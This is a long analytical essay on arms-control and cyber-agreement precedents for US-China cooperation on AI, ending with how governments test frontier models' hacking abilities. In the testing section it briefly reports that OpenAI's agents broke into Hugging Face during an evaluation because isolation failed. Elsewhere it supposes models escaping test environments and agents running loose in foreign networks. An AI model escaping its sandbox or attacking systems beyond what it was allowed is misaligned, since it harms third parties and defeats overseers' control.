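American and Soviet scientists had to find a way to measure underground nuclear explosions before their governments could enforce a limit on them. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set the limit at 150 kilotons, but the governments disagreed for years about how to check compliance. Soviet officials preferred seismology, which estimates the size of an explosion from tremors recorded far away. The Reagan administration considered those estimates too uncertain and wanted to put instruments beside the explosion, but Soviet officials disliked having foreigners so close to a nuclear device.

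In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried two methods of measuring the yield of a nuclear explosion. Soviet scientists took measurements on site at an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists did the same at a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The American method used an electrical cable in a hole close to the device. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable, and instruments on the surface recorded how quickly the cable shortened. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster, so the scientists could calculate the yield. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions for comparison.

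The governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. In 2022 the American risk reduction centre still recorded seven notices in each direction under the treaty. The experiment worked as diplomacy because each government could examine the other's instruments before relying on them, and each took the same risk on its own soil. Some of the scientists who met during the experiment later worked together to protect Russian nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

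A nuclear explosion has the same yield no matter who measures it, but a model's score on a hacking test depends on how the testers run it. American and Chinese testers could therefore both be honest and still disagree about the same model. This makes it more important to compare methods early, but it also means a single joint experiment would settle less than the US-Soviet one did in 1988.

When counting warheads, an inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds a real one by measuring the radiation it emits. But a detailed reading can reveal the warhead's materials and design, which no nuclear power will share.

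An information barrier avoids this problem by putting a computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer takes the full reading inside a sealed case, compares it with limits that both governments have agreed on, and shows only a green or red light. American, Russian and international experts worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002. Their computer would show the inspector only whether the container held plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

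The owner of the warhead fears that the box secretly stores the full reading, while the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show green every time. Designers have therefore used simple components that both can examine, and made several identical boxes. The inspector might pick one at random for the measurement and take another home to dismantle. Starting in 2007, British and Norwegian researchers built a working prototype together, partly to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could trust the result.

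In 2014, physicists at Princeton proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without collecting secret information about its design. The inspector would fire neutrons through the warhead and record the pattern on detectors behind it. Beforehand, the owner would secretly load the detectors with the reverse of the pattern that a genuine warhead produces. If the warhead is genuine, the two patterns add up to a uniform total that reveals nothing about the design. A fake would leave visible differences. The method still requires one warhead that everybody accepts as genuine, to serve as the standard.

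No arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to count warheads. The engineering is promising, but engineers spent decades on it while the warheads hardly changed. AI developers replace their models within months, so a barrier designed around one model could be obsolete before the two governments finished inspecting it. An AI version would have to check something that stays the same from one model to the next.

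### The American record with China

American and Chinese officials set up their first military arrangements in 1998, when relations were good. They signed an agreement in January to consult on maritime safety, and in April they agreed on a direct telephone line between their presidents. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, killing three people. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but President Jiang Zemin did not take President Bill Clinton's call for about a week.

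On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. In the first hours, American diplomats and commanders could not get senior Chinese officials to answer their calls, even though the leaders' hotline was working and the maritime agreement was in force.

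The 1998 US-China maritime agreement was weaker than the US-Soviet one it resembled. It provided for meetings but set no rules for captains or pilots. The American military wanted to discuss how the two sides could fly and sail safely near each other, while the Chinese military wanted American surveillance near China's coast to stop.

Some American critics opposed even copying the Soviet agreement. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* presents the argument that it was a Cold War instrument, that China would not keep its promises, and that international collision rules already covered the danger. The objection about promises is weak, because the United States did not trust the Soviet Union either. The difference between the navies is a more persuasive objection. Soviet warships operated all over the world, so both navies could benefit from rules for safe conduct. For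 years the Chinese navy stayed mostly near home, and the rules looked to Beijing like a way to make American patrols safer. China's navy now sails much farther, which gives it more reason to want the protection of such rules.

The US and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone line in 2008. In 2014 they signed memoranda on notifying each other of major military activities and on safe conduct when ships meet, adding rules for aircraft in 2015. None of these agreements was legally binding. By October 2023 the Pentagon had counted over 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. The Pentagon counted only Chinese behaviour, but the rules both militaries had signed were plainly not preventing these encounters.

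China also shows displeasure by refusing military contacts. It cancelled several sets of talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. In November 2023 the two presidents agreed to restore military contacts, and Austin spoke to a new Chinese defence minister in April 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*).

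Crisis communication has sometimes worked. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. The Chinese general took both calls, and Milley assured him that no attack was coming. In September 2024, China notified the United States before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. Chinese officials can evidently use a channel when they see a reason to. In the crises over the embassy bombing, the collision and the balloon, Beijing was angry and had not yet decided what to say.

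### Laboratories and spies

The closest precedent for American and Chinese technical experts comparing test methods ended badly. From the mid-1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts exchanged visits and worked on ways to guard and account for nuclear material and to verify arms agreements. They held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The work was defensive, and neither side had to show the other a weapon.

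In May 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads. Critics disputed much of the report, but exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories had already become impossible to defend politically, and they stopped. The two countries later resumed work on protecting civilian nuclear material and opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016, but the weapons laboratories never regained their earlier contacts.

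An exchange on AI testing could face the same accusation. Even if the test methods were harmless and the visitors honest, a theft elsewhere in the industry could end the programme. Exchanges of documents and results would be easier to defend than laboratory visits.

Visits have come up again in the nuclear talks. The United States accuses China of carrying out a small nuclear explosion, equivalent to ten tons of explosive, in June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), CNN reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had discussed visits to each other's test sites and that China had proposed visits between weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied proposing this. Even with visits, this dispute would be harder to settle than the one in 1988, because the alleged explosion was about ten thousand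 times smaller than the ones the scientists measured then.

### What has happened since the talks stopped

American and Chinese officials last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China suspended work on a second in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint statement promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in the statement for managing those risks or limiting arsenals.

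The militaries have made more progress than the arms control officials. Their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting on 2 and 3 November 2026, led by a Pentagon director and a Chinese senior colonel. The two sides discussed additional channels and how to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither that report nor Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) mentions a signing of the memorandum that the two governments promised in September.

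US and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under the 1998 maritime agreement and reviewed the 2014 rules for encounters, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). This is encouraging because China has often cancelled such meetings. But relations were warm that month, so the meeting is weak evidence that these talks would continue when relations are tense.

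Former officials have been discussing a more modest step, "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country looks for weaknesses in its own nuclear systems that could lead to accidental or unauthorized use. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, took a delegation to Beijing on 9 and 10 November to discuss these reviews (NTI, 2026). The participants worked on common principles for them and discussed how AI might add new risks. Each government could inspect its own weapons under those principles without showing anyone the results, much as it would test its own AI models under a shared standard.

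### Why China distrusts hotlines and transparency

Chinese officials have long argued that openness hurts the weaker country more. The United States has several times as many nuclear warheads as China and excellent satellites for finding China's. A smaller force survives an attack partly by being hard to find, so China would lose more protection than the United States by publishing the numbers and locations of its warheads. This is also why Beijing has traditionally refused arms control talks until Washington and Moscow make deep cuts. In his statement before the three-way meeting in Shenzhen, Xi neither repeated nor withdrew that condition.

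Beijing has a separate objection to hotlines. Chinese experts sometimes compare them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. American commanders who expect a phone call to keep any accident from escalating may fly more surveillance missions near China's coast. In a 2023 paper that Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote, China insisted on "the precedence of crisis prevention over crisis control" and accused unnamed parties of hypocrisy for creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. Beijing seems to use "prevention" to mean that the United States should stop the behaviour that causes the crisis.

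Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that risk reduction centres already satisfy the Chinese principle, because routine notices prevent crises. This is optimistic, since a notice that an American patrol is coming does not help if China objects to the patrol itself. The argument works better for AI accidents, because neither government wants a runaway agent and either can warn the other about one without conceding anything on Taiwan.

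The political system probably matters as much as the doctrine. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a Chinese government that is not used to routine communications without constant supervision from above. A Chinese officer who answers a foreign call before the leadership has decided on its position takes a personal risk. Sending a message on an agreed form, with wording the leadership approved months earlier, would be safer for that officer than a live conversation.

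China accepts military transparency with some of its neighbors. Under agreements signed in 1996 and 1997 with Russia and three Central Asian states, it exchanges data about forces near their shared borders and accepts up to four inspections a year. It has also agreed with Russia to give notice of missile launches. Unlike the United States, those governments do not arm Taiwan or patrol China's coast. This record suggests that Beijing decides case by case whether openness will help a stronger rival against it.

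China has usually treated being behind as a reason to disclose less, which is a problem for Bessent's argument that talks on AI are possible because the United States is ahead. But AI differs helpfully from nuclear weapons in that the weaker side's models are often easier to inspect. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can already examine them, while the leading American companies keep theirs on their own servers.

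### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Critics of the comparison point out that missiles can be counted. American satellites could photograph Soviet silos, so treaties could limit their number. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret, so a limit on the number of dangerous models would be almost impossible to verify. This is a strong argument against an AI version of New START.

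The US-Soviet hotline, the rules for warships and the notices of missile launches did not depend on counting weapons. An American captain could avoid a collision with a Soviet ship without knowing the size of the Soviet navy. Similarly, governments can warn each other about AI accidents even though models can be copied, which makes them hard to count.

The reply is right but incomplete, because these arrangements did depend on each side being able to see the events they covered. American satellites detect a missile launch whether or not Russia announces it, so the United States would know if Russia had failed to give notice. Similarly, both crews see a collision. When a model escapes from its test environment in a laboratory, outsiders may see nothing, and a government that keeps quiet may never be caught. Washington therefore could not treat China's silence as evidence that nothing had gone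 wrong.

Warnings are more credible when the other side will notice the event anyway and might mistake it for an attack. On 11 September 2001, Russia was bound to notice the American alert, and Washington badly wanted it to understand the reason. Washington would be in a similar position if it knew that an American AI agent was loose inside a Chinese network. This reasoning doesn't extend to a hidden laboratory failure, because the laboratory's owner could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

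Ownership is a more serious difference. Governments control their own missiles, but private companies build most frontier models, and a government can only pass on what it knows. Norway's rocket shows that this problem can be overcome, since the scientists' notice reached Moscow before the launch, and the failure came after Moscow had received it. Delay is harder to fix. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, recommends that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours, as New York's new law requires. The Moscow hotline could send an approved message in five minutes, but a line that fast would be of little use if the company took three days to tell the American government.

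Rapid change in AI affects some precedents more than others. The 1988 message formats described missiles that stayed in service for years, but a test written for this year's AI models may be too easy for next year's. Incident rules stay useful longer because if a system breaks into a hospital's network, officials can describe the damage without knowing which model did it.

The same GCSP article argues that states usually start with narrow, practical measures and build from there, as they did with the risk reduction centres. But fear also motivated much of the cooperation. The hotline followed the Cuban crisis, the warship rules followed years of collisions, and the 1983 scares strengthened the campaign for message centres. After a frightening collision in 2001, Washington and Beijing still took 13 years to agree on rules for future encounters, so even a bad AI accident might not lead to quick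 agreement.

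## Have agreements on hacking worked?

Hacking is harder to observe than a near miss at sea, because a victim may not notice the intruder for months and even then may not know who it was. Agreements on hacking are therefore a closer guide than the naval rules to how governments might handle AI incidents. The United States has made such agreements with both Russia and China. The best known is the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping. In the months after it, Chinese hacking of American companies was far below its earlier level, but the decline had begun more than a year before it was made.

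### Lines between Washington and Moscow

In June 2013, Obama and President Vladimir Putin of Russia approved three channels for communicating about cyber incidents. The White House said these would help keep a misunderstood incident from causing a crisis. The two countries' computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks, would regularly exchange technical details of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory. For incidents of national concern, either government could send a formal inquiry through the nuclear risk reduction centres. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could call the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council on a secure line.

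Neither the United States nor Russia promised to stop hacking the other, but they created a working group to assess new threats and propose joint measures. The group first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting*. Four months later, Russia annexed Crimea, and the United States suspended the presidential commission that included the group.

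The link through the nuclear centres kept working. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about hacking of American election systems. According to later American press reports, Russia confirmed the next day that it had received the message, and after the election it denied the accusation. But the three channels were meant to clear up misunderstandings, and Washington believed that Russia was interfering on purpose.

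Each government came to think the other was using the channels in bad faith. After meeting President Joe Biden in Geneva in June 2021, Putin said Russia had answered all American requests about cyber incidents in depth while Washington had ignored Russia's, according to PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*. Artur Lyukmanov, a Russian foreign ministry official, later said Washington had never used the 2013 hotlines to present "hard evidence" of Russian attacks, TASS reported. Both statements are self-serving, but hard evidence is difficult to share because it might show the suspect how American intelligence was watching it.

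PIR Center, a Russian think tank, counts the talks that followed the Geneva summit as the third attempt at cyber cooperation between Russia and the United States in a decade. The talks had at least one visible result. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded payment, and said it had acted at Washington's request. Russia could arrest criminals without admitting to any hacking of its own, and it could decide when to do so. It made these arrests while its troops were massing near Ukraine. The full-scale invasion began six weeks later and ended the cooperation.

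### The path to the 2015 agreement

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant accused a Chinese army unit of stealing from companies for years. Two months later the United States and China agreed to set up a cyber working group. Diplomats led the group, which first met that July. By then Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had leaked documents about US surveillance, and American complaints about Chinese spying carried less weight.

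On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, its first such charges against officials of a foreign government. Beijing suspended the working group almost immediately, and it never resumed.

The United States continued to press China over hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, including those who stole trade secrets. By September, newspapers were reporting that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals. Before his state visit to Washington that month, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's top official for domestic security, for several days of talks. The presidents announced an agreement on 25 September.

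The agreement's central promise, according to the White House, was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

Each part of that wording narrows the promise. A government breaks it only by stealing or by knowingly helping a thief, so it could blame a freelance hacker and deny knowing about the theft. The purpose of the theft also matters. If Chinese hackers took the design of a fighter jet's radar from an American manufacturer, they would break the promise by giving it to a Chinese radar company to help it win customers, but not by using it to help China's air force. An investigator who watches the file leave the network usually cannot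 tell how it will be used.

The promise also left out spying on governments, which both countries intended to continue. Earlier in 2015, American officials had discovered that hackers, probably Chinese, had stolen personnel records on more than 20 million people from a federal agency. The agreement would have allowed that theft. It did not ban breaking into power grids or water systems either, which American officials have since accused a Chinese group they call Volt Typhoon of doing. It had no way to verify compliance and no penalty for violations.

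The promise required little of Washington, because the United States had long said that it spied for national security and not to help American companies. China had not accepted that distinction before, so its agreement was a change of position. China published the same text in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), which also includes a vaguer statement that states and companies should not use illegal methods to turn technological advantages into commercial gain. As with the AI texts of 2026, there was no treaty. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for Congress by Rennack and Theohary, describes details that the White House released soon after the visit.

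The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity in good time, and to cooperate on investigations as far as their national laws allowed. They created a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year to review how quickly and well each side had responded. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side. China's side included the ministries of public security and state security, so some of its officials supervised hackers.

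The agreement included a hotline for officials to escalate problems with requests for help, not to warn of an attack in progress. The first ministerial meeting took place on schedule in December 2015, but the hotline did not open until August 2016, eleven months after the presidents announced it. The two governments held three ministerial meetings before Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced them with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

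### Counting break-ins

Standing beside Xi, Obama asked, "are words followed by actions?" and kept open the threat of sanctions, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*. Nine months later, FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant, made the most detailed public attempt to answer that question.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviews the activity of 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counts 262 network compromises by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, including only cases in which a group entered a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients, its monitoring service and its security products.

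To attribute cyberattacks, or work out who was responsible for them, FireEye's analysts combined clues such as the language settings in the malware, the hours the hackers worked and the servers they used. Hackers can plant false clues, but they tend to make mistakes over a long operation. The combined clues can link a break-in to a group in China with some confidence, but they are much weaker evidence that the Chinese government ordered it. FireEye doubted that all 72 groups received the same direction from the state.

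Monthly intrusions fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016), a news report in China Watch Canada. A Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), reported that intrusions had fallen 90 per cent in two years and that China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

FireEye's clients were not a random sample of companies. The monthly chart also counts every compromise active in a given month, so a six-month break-in apparently appears six times, and the figure could fall partly because defenders were removing intruders sooner. The counts for the last few months are probably also too low, because victims had not yet discovered some of the newest break-ins. These problems could exaggerate the decline, but they are unlikely to have created one that started two years before the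 count ended. FireEye also sold protection from hackers, so it had little reason to make up a decline in hacking.

A more serious problem is that FireEye counted break-ins, while the presidents had promised to stop a particular kind of theft. In the nine months after the agreement, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One had entered an American technology company in August 2015 and by March 2016 was gathering files on navigation software, apparently to remove them. In April and May 2016, three groups entered four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them, though FireEye saw no data leave. Navigation software is useful to both an air force and a manufacturer, so even a confirmed theft of those files might not have clearly breached the agreement.

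### Why did Chinese hacking decline?

The decline began in mid-2014, soon after the Justice Department charged the five officers and more than a year before the agreement, so the promise cannot have started it. American officials credited the indictments with persuading the Chinese military to steal less from companies, according to China Watch Canada. Many Americans had dismissed the charges as symbolic, since China was never going to hand the officers over.

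The threat of sanctions may then have added to the effect. FireEye found a further drop just before Xi's visit in September 2015 and suggested that Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. If so, somebody in Beijing could reduce the hacking at short notice, which would make it harder for China to blame uncontrolled hackers. But the drop came during a longer decline, and a few quiet weeks in one company's data could also be due to chance.

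Xi's reforms are another possible explanation. He was centralising control of the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain, possibly including army hackers who stole company secrets for money on the side. At the end of 2015 he moved the military's cyber units into a new force. On this account, China was bringing its hackers under control for its own reasons and gave up little by making the promise to Obama.

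If American pressure caused the decline in hacking, it should mainly have protected American companies, whereas reorganising the army should have reduced hacking everywhere. The evidence is mixed. FireEye's data show a decline in other countries as well as in the United States, which suggests the reforms were responsible. But the data cover only 80 break-ins across 25 countries, about three each, which is too few to show a trend in most of them. Meanwhile, some groups turned to new targets. One stopped attacking American organisations and broke into ones in Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using American servers as a base. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* reports a burst of spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms from late 2015. This shift fits American pressure better, though the reformed military may have become more interested in its neighbours.

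The hackers may have become harder to catch. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused, though it could not count break-ins it missed. Some of the work also seems to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were generally more careful. FireEye saw no coordinated change of methods, and one group attacked chemical companies with the same tools for two years. But this is weak evidence against this explanation, because the groups FireEye could still see were the ones that had not learned to hide.

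Later American findings show that the theft did not stop for good. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still breaking into American companies' networks to steal trade secrets. That report was the legal basis for tariffs, so the Trade Representative had a motive to find violations. But in November a senior National Security Agency official, Rob Joyce, also said that China was violating the agreement, though he acknowledged that hacking had fallen sharply after 2015. In December US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign against companies that run computer systems for other businesses, and said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

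According to the December charges, that campaign began around 2014, so it continued throughout the period when China appeared to be keeping its promise. Chinese theft from American companies most likely fell a great deal but never ended, then grew again as relations worsened. American pressure and Xi's reforms probably both contributed to the fall, and the agreement may have prolonged it. Nobody can measure how much each contributed, because the indictments, the threat of sanctions and the reforms overlapped.

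### Norms and a phone book at the United Nations

The 2015 agreement also endorsed a UN report that experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, had completed that summer. The report contained 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

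Under another norm, a state should respond to "appropriate" requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to stop attacks from its own territory on such infrastructure. The norm is not legally binding, though people sometimes call it a duty. It sets no deadline, and each government decides which requests are appropriate. If a Chinese hospital network were under attack from a server in Texas, the norm would give Beijing grounds to ask Washington for help and to complain if Washington ignored the request.

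Since 2026 a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, has been responsible for the norms. It has inherited the disagreements of earlier negotiations, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Some states think the existing norms are sufficient and that governments should put them into practice. Russia wants a binding treaty and repeated the demand in July, as namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports.

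The forum's most practical tool is a global directory of contact points, the diplomats and technical experts whom other governments can reach about a cyber incident. Experts proposed it in 2015, and it opened on 9 May 2024. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) lists both the United States and China among the states that hesitated at first. Objections included cost, overlap with existing networks and national sovereignty. Governments accepted the directory once they could build it in small steps, and later agreed to tests and exercises that had attracted little support when proposed separately.

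When the directory launched, 92 states had named a contact. Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, put the number at more than 115 in July 2025, which is about three-fifths of UN members. To test the directory, UN staff email every contact and ask for a reply within 24 hours. The contacts held their first simulated crisis in March 2025, but Dominioni notes that states have still not agreed on a standard message form.

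There is little public evidence that governments use the directory in real emergencies. When delegates discussed it on 23 July 2026, they talked mostly about tests, training and good practice. Argentina's delegate said its success would depend on periodic tests and on states being confident enough to use it, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Australia's delegate warned against overwhelming contacts with requests. Vanuatu's delegate pointed out that in small governments the same few officials may have to serve as contacts for this directory, a separate cybercrime network and several regional ones.

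Tonga's delegate gave a more encouraging example, but it did not depend on the directory. After hackers attacked the country's health system in 2025, partners it already worked with quickly helped, and Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later jointly named the attackers. The United States and China do not routinely work together on cyberattacks, so a name and an email address would be more useful to them than to close partners, though they would also trust it less.

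States failed to agree on other measures that would have been useful for AI. Several governments proposed a common glossary of technical terms, but others thought it would take too long and fail, and the final text only encourages states to share their own definitions. This suggests that Washington and Beijing may struggle to agree quickly on what counts as an AI incident. China and other states also wanted responsible reporting of software flaws to count as a confidence-building measure. It is not on the final list of eight, although a similar idea is among the 11 norms. The forum's specialist groups will have another chance to discuss practical steps when they meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

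### When agreements produced results

The 2015 agreement was followed by the best results of any of these arrangements, though it was only partly responsible for them. Its narrow promise helped, because Xi could accept it and keep spying on the US government, while Obama did not have to change anything. A ban on all hacking would have failed at once, because neither president intended to stop hacking.

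The agreement also had senior officials behind it. The diplomats in the 2013 working group had no authority over Chinese hackers, whereas Meng oversaw the police and the civilian intelligence service. The ministers who met afterwards had to account for unanswered requests twice a year. When those meetings lapsed after 2017, both governments lost a regular chance to raise complaints before disputes became public.

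Sanctions on the eve of a state visit would also have humiliated Xi, and he could avoid them by making a promise. That incentive weakened in 2018, when the Trump administration imposed tariffs over a long list of grievances. China would have faced most of the tariffs even if it had kept the promise, so it had less reason to restrain its hackers.

Finally, outsiders could observe some of the hacking. Private companies investigated break-ins in their clients' networks and published what they found, so neither government had to reveal its own intelligence to show that hacking had fallen. Only one case had all these advantages, so it is impossible to tell whether all of them were necessary.

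In the 2015 agreement that succeeded, China promised to refrain from certain hacking, and the United States could threaten to punish it if the hacking continued. Most of the proposals for AI would instead require a government to act, such as by sending a warning or answering a question, and it is harder to punish a government for staying silent. Promises to share information and help have a much weaker record. Russia and the United States accused each other of withholding answers or evidence, and Moscow's clearest act of help was to arrest a criminal gang that mattered little to it.

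## How does each country test frontier models?

Bessent has offered to exchange testing practices with China, but the two countries mostly test for different things. US government testers concentrate on whether a model could help someone hack a network or build a weapon, and developers participate voluntarily. Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the domestic market if it fails a test that mainly covers the content of its answers. Some Chinese researchers also test for severe risks, but they cannot keep a model off the market.

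### A hacking test, step by step

To test whether a model can hack a company by itself, government testers first choose the tasks. In a hypothetical example, they set up a practice network for a fictional insurer and build in a ten-step attack path from a junior employee's laptop to the customer database. Each step requires something real intruders do, such as stealing a password or exploiting an unpatched server.

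The testers run this network on machines with no internet connection. Otherwise the model could look up the answers or attack a real company by mistake. This isolation is hard to get right, which is how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

A model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to a program that runs its commands and returns the results. They may add a network scanner, a file for notes, or several copies of the model working together. They also limit how long it can work, usually by capping the number of tokens (fragments of text) it reads and writes. Testers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability, and poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

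Next they decide how many attempts to give the model, since it may take a different route each time. They score each attempt by whether the model reached the database, or by how many of the ten steps it completed. Finally they compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which a developer or government calls for extra precautions.

Two honest, competent testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model if they use different thresholds. Suppose the model breaks into the insurer's database in one try out of ten on average. An American tester whose threshold is success in half of all tries would clear it. A Chinese tester who flags any model that succeeds once in ten tries would probably flag it, because the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

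Agreeing on the rule would only partly solve this. If both testers flagged the model whenever it succeeded at least once in ten tries, each would flag it 65 per cent of the time, and they would disagree by chance in about 45 per cent of comparisons. They would do better to run a hundred tries each and report the success rate, which would usually come out between 4 and 16 per cent. But each try can take a model many hours, and someone would have to pay for them.

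The right threshold also depends on the attacker. A criminal gang that can cheaply attack hundreds of companies needs only an occasional success, whereas a spy who would lose access after setting off one alarm needs a model that succeeds the first time. In practice, attempts may not be independent. If the testers let the model keep notes on its failures, its chances should improve on later attempts.

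Government testers got nearly the same result in July 2026, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of its ten attempts. The most capable American models had completed it in six or seven.

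One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the true rate was 10 per cent, another team running the same test would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no successes. The average number of steps is more informative because it reflects progress in all ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had been given access. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, since the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

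Testers' other choices can matter as much as the number of attempts. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Chinese company Z.ai ran it on its own model and described the settings in *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai allowed 300 rounds of interaction and, for each task, credited the model with everything it achieved in any of three revisions. It let the model reach only a few essential websites, to prevent cheating.

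Counting a milestone as reached if any run reaches it gives a higher score than averaging the runs. A model with a 30 per cent chance of reaching a milestone in one run has about a 66 per cent chance of reaching it in at least one of three independent runs. A tester who averaged the runs would report about 30 per cent for the same model. If two governments exchanged their results without their scoring methods, they could easily conclude that one model was more dangerous than another when only the scoring differed.

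### Testing in the United States

CAISI does most of the US government's unclassified testing of frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although the abbreviation CAISI is better known.

The U.S. center cannot block a model's release. It relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the coming dialogue. Its current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also has to assess foreign models, check them for backdoors, and help "ensure U.S. dominance" of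 international standards. That last duty would make it awkward to discuss common standards with Chinese officials.

President Trump added classified testing with an executive order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three bodies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. They are the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that none of this authorizes a licensing requirement.

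The 30 days come before a model's release to partners, not its release to the public. The government could therefore test a model like Mythos Preview before Apple or Microsoft started using it to repair their software. The length was a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also added the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

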